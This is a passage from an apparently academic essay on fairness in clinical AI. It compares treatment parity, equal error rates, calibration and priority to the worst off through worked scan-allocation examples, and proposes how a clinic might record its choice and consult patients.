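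L is the liability and k is the patient's cost minus the doctor's revenue, with liability and revenue weighted by how much the doctor cares about them. For Group A, L is zero. Suppose the groups are the same size, k is 0.02, and κ is 2.5 times the developer's fee for Group A and 6 times the fee for Group B. The developer's most profitable choices are then:

| Liability (L) | Accuracy, A and B | Share of patients for whom the doctor uses AI, A and B |
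|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% and 67% | 76% and 29% |
| 0.10 | 90% and 68% | 76% and 26% |
| 0.16 | 74% and 74% | 43% and 43% |

A small liability makes the doctor use the AI less for Group B, the patients the rule is meant to protect. When the liability exceeds about 0.15, the developer does better by making the tool equally accurate for both groups, and the doctor uses it more for Group B. With other parameter values, the developer's investment in accuracy for Group B can increase that use even before accuracy is equal.

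But equal accuracy here comes mostly from levelling down, since Group A loses 16 points and Group B gains 7. Luan and colleagues also show that a law requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups if payments encourage doctors to overuse AI. Suppose the AI in this example costs each patient 0.22 and the doctor's weighted revenue is 0.20, so k is still 0.02. Without liability, using the AI leaves Group A worse off by the equivalent of 0.8 correct treatments per 100 patients, and Group B by 3.7. Under the equal-accuracy law, each group loses 4.0. If the doctor gained nothing from using the AI, the same law would help Group B and harm only Group A.

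The model shows that these effects are possible, but it includes no data on their size or frequency. It also simplifies the liability rule. Under the real rule, doctors are not liable for every error, and a tool is not exempt just because it is equally accurate for each group. The assumption that doctors know a tool's accuracy for each group is especially doubtful, because studies of AI devices seldom report it in any depth. If HHS's retreat from disparate impact has made the expected liability small, the model predicts that developers will keep selling unequal tools, and that doctors will use them somewhat less for the disadvantaged group than they would with no liability at all.

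## Choosing a standard when the two still conflict

The clinic in the scan example has accurate risk scores and no faulty inputs or targets left to fix. With a 20% risk threshold for everyone, it misses 20% of ill patients in Group A and 33% in Group B. Lowering the threshold to 10% for Group B would close the gap, but patients at the same risk would then get different advice. Unless someone finds a better test, the clinic has to choose between the two standards and give its reasons.

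### The case for treatment parity

The oldest argument for treatment parity is that like cases should be treated alike, so a difference in advice needs a reason. If two patients have the same risk and would gain equally from a scan, being in different groups is not a reason to advise them differently.

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) reports the objection that the principle of treating similar people similarly is empty until someone decides which similarities count. Two patients from different groups are alike only if their group is ignored, and the principle gives no reason to ignore it. Medicine has a better answer than most fields because the value of a scan depends on the chance that the patient is ill, and once that chance is known, the patient's group makes no difference to the scan's value.

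Another argument is that nobody should be judged by the average of a group. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, imagine a car insurer with two models for setting a driver's premium. One uses only that driver's own record. The other uses the accidents of people of similar age and sex, so a careful driver may pay more because of other people's crashes.

If this argument banned all use of group data, it would rule out most of medicine. Doctors can use blood pressure to predict heart attacks only because researchers have followed other people with high blood pressure. Binns notes that even a model built to treat similar individuals similarly bases its prediction for each person on earlier people with the same features. Defenders of the principle also accept exceptions. According to Viganò and colleagues, an emergency doctor should use statistics based on a patient's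 race if doing so raises the chance of saving that patient's life, and anyone may rely on group data when individual information is missing or too costly. The argument therefore supports a more modest duty to prefer individual evidence, such as a test for G6PD deficiency, when it is available.

The third argument concerns race. Tan and Benos (2025), in *Addressing Intersectionality, Explainability, and Ethics in AI-Driven Diagnostics*, object that labels such as "Black" and "Asian" hide great diversity. African populations, for example, are more genetically diverse than those of other continents. They add that using race as a stand-in for biology reinforces the false belief that races are biologically distinct. These are good reasons to avoid basing advice on race, but they hardly apply to age. They also do not justify leaving race out of the records, because evaluators need it to find racial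 gaps in accuracy. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* sensibly suggests that a system should consider skin tone when it screens for skin cancer, but that skin tone should not inappropriately affect a patient's access to care.

### The case for accuracy parity

The main argument for accuracy parity is that no group should bear more than its share of a system's mistakes. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* holds that groups should have equal rates of missed disease even when the disease is rarer in one of them. A higher rate in any group puts the ill people in it at a disadvantage, whatever the cause.

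Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) focuses on the balance between the two kinds of error. Hedden (2021) explains in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that if the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate differs between groups, the system may be erring on the side of caution for one group and doing the reverse for the other. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof.

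A difference between groups in the ratio of the two error rates is weak evidence that a system weighs those errors differently for each group. In the earlier example with three kinds of record, the system counted a missed illness as four false alarms in both groups. The ratio was still 3.25 in the 20% group (40.6% to 12.5%) and 0.39 in the 10% group (15.6% to 40%), only because the groups had different mixes of records.

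A related argument is that a health service shared by everyone owes each group equal benefit. In their study of Stanford hospital records, Pfohl and colleagues define this as equal expected utility, where missed illnesses and false alarms both reduce a patient's utility. If the requirement applies separately to ill patients and healthy patients, it amounts to equal false negative and false positive rates. If it applies to each group as a whole, the result can be quite different. Suppose the clinic counts a missed illness as four false alarms and uses the 20% threshold for everyone:

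- Group A: 20 missed × 4 + 120 false alarms = 200
- Group B: 25 missed × 4 + 100 false alarms = 200

The total harm happens to be exactly the same in both groups, although the false negative rate is much higher in Group B. Anyone who argues from equal benefit therefore has to say whether equal benefit is owed to ill patients or to the whole group.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden argues that equal error rates are not a requirement of fairness at all. In his example, each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. A system reads the label, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate:

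| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share correct | 80% | 60% |

The argument has three steps:

1. The system is perfectly fair. It uses only the relevant information, ignores the rooms, and predicts as well as anyone could.
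2. It violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers. Only calibration within groups survives.
3. A perfectly fair system cannot violate a requirement of fairness, so none of the ten is one.

Unequal base rates can't explain the result, because half the coins in each room land heads. The example is consistent with requiring calibration but doesn't prove that it is required. Hedden separately argues for calibration on the grounds that without it, the same score would be different evidence in different groups.

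Viganò and colleagues reply that people differ from coins because a patient's risk has to be estimated from other people's records, whereas anyone can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times. If judging people in this way needs a special justification, equal error rates could be part of it, even though they are unnecessary for coins. This shows only that such a requirement is possible, and Viganò and colleagues do not claim to know which criterion, if any, is required.

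Hedden also has a second version that weakens their reply. It replaces the coins with any calibrated prediction about people, such as who will default on a loan, and again assigns the people to rooms at random. These predictions can be based on other people's data. Error rates may still differ between the rooms, even though nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. But Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, has been a basis of oppression and affects the features that a system uses.

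Other critics doubt that calibration deserves its special place. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that it cannot ensure that a score means the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. Suppose 400 patients are given a 10% risk:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients who fall ill | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
| White patients who fall ill | 5 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
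| Total | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 40 of 400 |

The score is calibrated by race and by sex, yet it is much too low for Black women. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group a patient belongs to. A designer therefore has to choose which groups to calibrate for, and it makes more sense to measure the size of each error than to label a score calibrated or not. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* measures miscalibration this way.

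*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) concludes that miscalibration is unfair in some settings and not in others. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that people do not usually think miscalibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker criterion, Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates.

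In medicine there is a good reason to keep calibration, at least near a threshold. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, describes a score that means an 80% chance of re-arrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants. A judge who detains everyone with that score is in effect using a lower threshold for Black defendants. Likewise, a heart-risk score that is too low for one group in effect raises that group's threshold for a statin.

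Hedden's argument shows that unequal error rates alone do not prove unfairness, although he accepts that they can be evidence of it. It does not settle whom the clinic should scan, because it concerns predictions and not the decisions based on them. Hedden would sometimes accept different thresholds for different groups, but he also suggests looking for remedies elsewhere. If a congestion charge hurts poorer drivers, for instance, a city could keep the charge and cut their taxes. The clinic might similarly keep one threshold and spend money on fixing whatever makes illness harder to detect in Group B.

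### Would a missed patient rather be in the other group?

Long argues against equal false positive rates more directly, and says similar arguments apply to false negatives. He imagines a teacher who marks papers from two classes. In both classes, 20% of the papers marked B deserved an A. But the second class has fewer papers that deserve an A, so 40% of them get a B, compared with 10% in the first class. Filbert, a student in the second class who deserved an A but got a B, complains that the marking was unfair to his class.

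Long's reply is that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other class, because the teacher would have marked the same paper the same way. If unequal error rates give nobody a reason to wish they were in the other group, they give nobody grounds to complain of unfairness, so they are not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

If the clinic misses an ill patient in Group B because her risk score is 10%, it would also have missed her had she been in Group A with the same record. Long's argument seems right in this case.

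But belonging to another group might have changed her record. If a rash is harder to see on dark skin, a patient with dark skin has good reason to wish hers were as visible as it would be on white skin. Long's first premise is then false. The patient's complaint is that the system relies on information that reveals less about people like her. Better images or another test would change that, but a lower threshold would not. A gap in false negative rates is therefore a reason to look for better information about a group, even when its risk scores are calibrated.

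Long allows different thresholds when the same mistake does more harm in one group. Suppose a missed illness is normally as bad as four false alarms, but as bad as nine for patients who cannot easily return to the clinic. The right threshold for those patients falls from 20% to 10%. The clinic should ask patients whether they can return, though, instead of guessing from their group. Long also notes that errors can do more harm when they are concentrated in one community. Missed infections are a medical example, because a patient whose infection is missed may infect neighbours.

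### Whether the conflict is only apparent

Binns holds that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle, because either can express the same view of why groups differ. Suppose a college believes that applicants from a disadvantaged group would have scored 100 points higher on an entrance test without the obstacles they faced. It can require equal admission rates, a group measure, or treat a score of 1,500 from that group as similar to 1,600 from the other, an individual measure. If the college instead believes that the difference reflects free choices, it can compare raw scores or require calibration.

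| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare the raw scores | Calibration |
| Unjust conditions | Adjust the scores for group | Equal admission rates |

On this view, the college's real disagreement is about what causes the gap, and it can express its answer with either kind of measure.

Redefining which patients count as similar works well when a measurement is wrong. Once a designer counts an HbA1c of 5.5% with G6PD deficiency as similar to 6.4% without it, treating individuals better also narrows the gap between groups. It works less well for the clinic, where the scores are already right. Injustice may explain why illness is harder to detect in Group B, but it does not change how much a patient with a 10% risk gains from a scan. The clinic could declare that a 10% risk in Group B is similar to a 20% risk in Group A. Its two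 thresholds would then formally satisfy treatment parity, but justifying that declaration would reopen the original dispute.

The causes of the gap matter more when care is scarce. If Group B was denied its share of care in the past, that could be a reason to give it some priority now.

### The most accurate advice for each patient

Sabuncu, Wang and Nguyen reject parity as a goal in a 2025 article in *NEJM AI*. As Tan and Benos describe their view, developers should make a system as accurate as possible for each subpopulation, using characteristics such as race and sex where these help, and should prioritize this over equality between groups.

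The view is attractive because patients don't compete for accurate diagnoses. A woman with a suspicious mole gains nothing when someone else's mole is misread. *Fairness without sacrificing accuracy in skin AI* describes a similar approach to skin diagnosis that aims for the best performance in each group separately.

Tan and Benos reply that someone still has to define the groups. Broad groups hide differences, while narrow groups leave too few patients to learn from and make it easier to identify individuals in the data. They also doubt that patients who share sensitive information always understand how others will use it.

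A duty to give each patient the best available advice does not determine whose advice to invest in improving next. Gao and colleagues give the example of polygenic risk scores, which combine the effects of many genetic variants. These scores are often less accurate for people of non-European ancestry because earlier genetic studies included too few of them. The best advice available to these patients is therefore worse because of past decisions about whom to study.

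Aiming for the fewest errors would often favour the smaller group. In the earlier learning-curve example, adding 4,800 patients to the smaller group cut its error rate by 2.5 percentage points, while adding them to the larger group would cut its rate by only 0.06 points. Adding them to the smaller group therefore prevents more errors in total unless the system serves over 45 times as many people from the larger group.

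That agreement may no longer hold if records from the smaller group cost far more to collect, or if errors in advice to that group persist until someone develops an expensive new test. Improving advice for the majority could then prevent more errors per dollar, and the developer would need some principle of fairness to justify helping the minority first.

### Priority to the worst off

If equality between groups is valuable in itself, then levelling down makes things better in one respect. In the scan example, ignoring some of Group A's flags closed the gap but helped nobody. *MEDFAIR* warns that lowering performance for the better-served group may violate the basic medical principles of doing good and avoiding harm. A defender of equality can reasonably reply that equality is only one value among several and that the harm outweighs it here, but they then concede that equality is not a sufficient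 reason to withhold a scan.

The priority view avoids the problem. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so there is no reason to harm Group A unless someone else gains. But applying it requires a weight for how much more the benefit matters and a way to identify the worst off. The worst off could be the members of the group with the higher false negative rate, or the sickest patients in either group.

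### The same two choices

First, suppose the clinic has enough scanners that one patient's scan doesn't take a scan away from anyone else. A missed illness again counts as much as four false alarms.

| Rule | Harm in Group A | Harm in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 20% for everyone | 200 | 200 |
| Threshold of 20% for Group A and 10% for Group B | 200 | 250 |
| Threshold of 20% for everyone, but ignore one in six of Group A's flags | 233 | 200 |

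Suppose a missed illness is so serious that anyone with a risk of at least 10% would gain from a scan. The clinic has 500 such patients but only 350 scans. If it scans the patients at highest risk, it misses 45 ill patients. Moving 40 of those scans to Group B to equalise the false negative rates raises the number missed to 49.

| Position | Enough scans | 350 scans for 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
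| Treatment parity, by risk | One threshold | Highest risk first |
| Equal false negative rates | Lower threshold for Group B | Move 40 scans to Group B |
| Calibration only | Does not decide | Does not decide |
| Most accurate advice for each patient | One threshold | Does not decide, unless the aim is also to miss the fewest patients |
| Priority to the worst off | One threshold | Depends on the weight |

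When there are enough scans, the case for one threshold is strong, because treatment parity, accuracy for each patient and priority to the worst off all support it. Lowering the threshold for Group B would do that group more harm than good, so anyone defending equal false negative rates would have to explain why the group's members should accept that.

The positions lead to different choices when scans are rationed. Moving the 40 scans loses two diagnoses in Group A for each one it gains in Group B, so the priority view supports the move only if finding an ill patient in Group B matters at least twice as much as finding one in Group A. That is hard to justify if the patients are equally ill, but easier if those in Group B have much poorer health or little other care.

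The answer also depends on how the clinic measures who is worse off. To equalize false negative rates, the clinic has to move 40 scans. If it compares missed patients per 1,000 members of each group, moving about 17 scans is enough, and it then misses about 23 patients per 1,000 in each group.

If there were only 250 scans, the 150 patients at 60% risk would each get one, leaving 100 for the 200 patients at 20% risk. Treatment parity would then require a lottery in which all 200 had the same chance.

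*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (2018) likewise distinguishes equal patient outcomes, equal performance and equal allocation of resources, and advises clinicians when to prioritize each. When advice to one patient takes nothing from others, a sensible default is to apply one threshold to the most accurate scores available and use any remaining gap between groups to decide where to invest in better tests. When care is rationed, the clinic should start with the patients who would benefit most. If it departs from that order to help a disadvantaged group, it should state how much weight it gives that group and how many more patients it expects to miss as a result.

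All the positions except "calibration only" also favour better information about Group B over ignoring some of Group A's flags.

### Recording the choice

The reasons should be written down with the similarity standard before the system is used. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that when AI helps allocate medical resources, accuracy is not enough and fairness requires explainability. A patient who does not get a scan should be able to find out why. Simple rules also need a record. A panel convened by two US health agencies applied its *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* to rules derived from data as well as to AI.

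For the clinic with 350 scans, the record might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is being decided? | Which of 500 patients get a scan |
| What gap remains? | The clinic misses 20% of ill patients in Group A and 33% in Group B |
| What has been tried? | Staff have checked the inputs and the target, and no better test is available |
| Which standard comes first? | Treatment parity: patients at the same risk have the same claim to a scan |
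| Why? | Equal false negative rates would mean four more missed patients in total |
| Who loses? | Four ill patients in Group B whom the clinic would have found by moving 40 scans |
| What would change the decision? | Evidence that a missed illness does at least twice as much harm in Group B |
| What will the clinic do about the gap? | Fund research on a test for Group B patients at 10% risk |
| Who decided, and whom did they consult? | Named committee members, and patients from both groups |
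| When will they review it? | After a year, or sooner if a better test or more scans become available |

Patients should have a say before the committee decides. Chien and colleagues recommend involving the people affected as well as experts, since no technical definition of fairness suits every case. But asking patients whether they want a fair system will not reveal much. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, a person with Parkinson's expected AI to make diagnosis fairer because "it works equally for everybody", which could mean the same rule for everyone or the same accuracy for everyone.

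It would be better to show patients the actual choice: "One option would miss 45 of 175 ill patients, with a higher share missed in Group B. The other would miss 49, with equal shares missed in both groups. Which would you choose, and why?" The committee should record each group's answers separately, because a larger group could otherwise outvote a smaller one. If it goes against either group's preference, it should publish its reasons.

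Patients should be free to reject both standards. Binns notes that an organisation may lack legitimate authority to make such a decision with a machine learning system, even if its assumptions are correct. The record should therefore explain what the clinic would do without the system and who can end its use.
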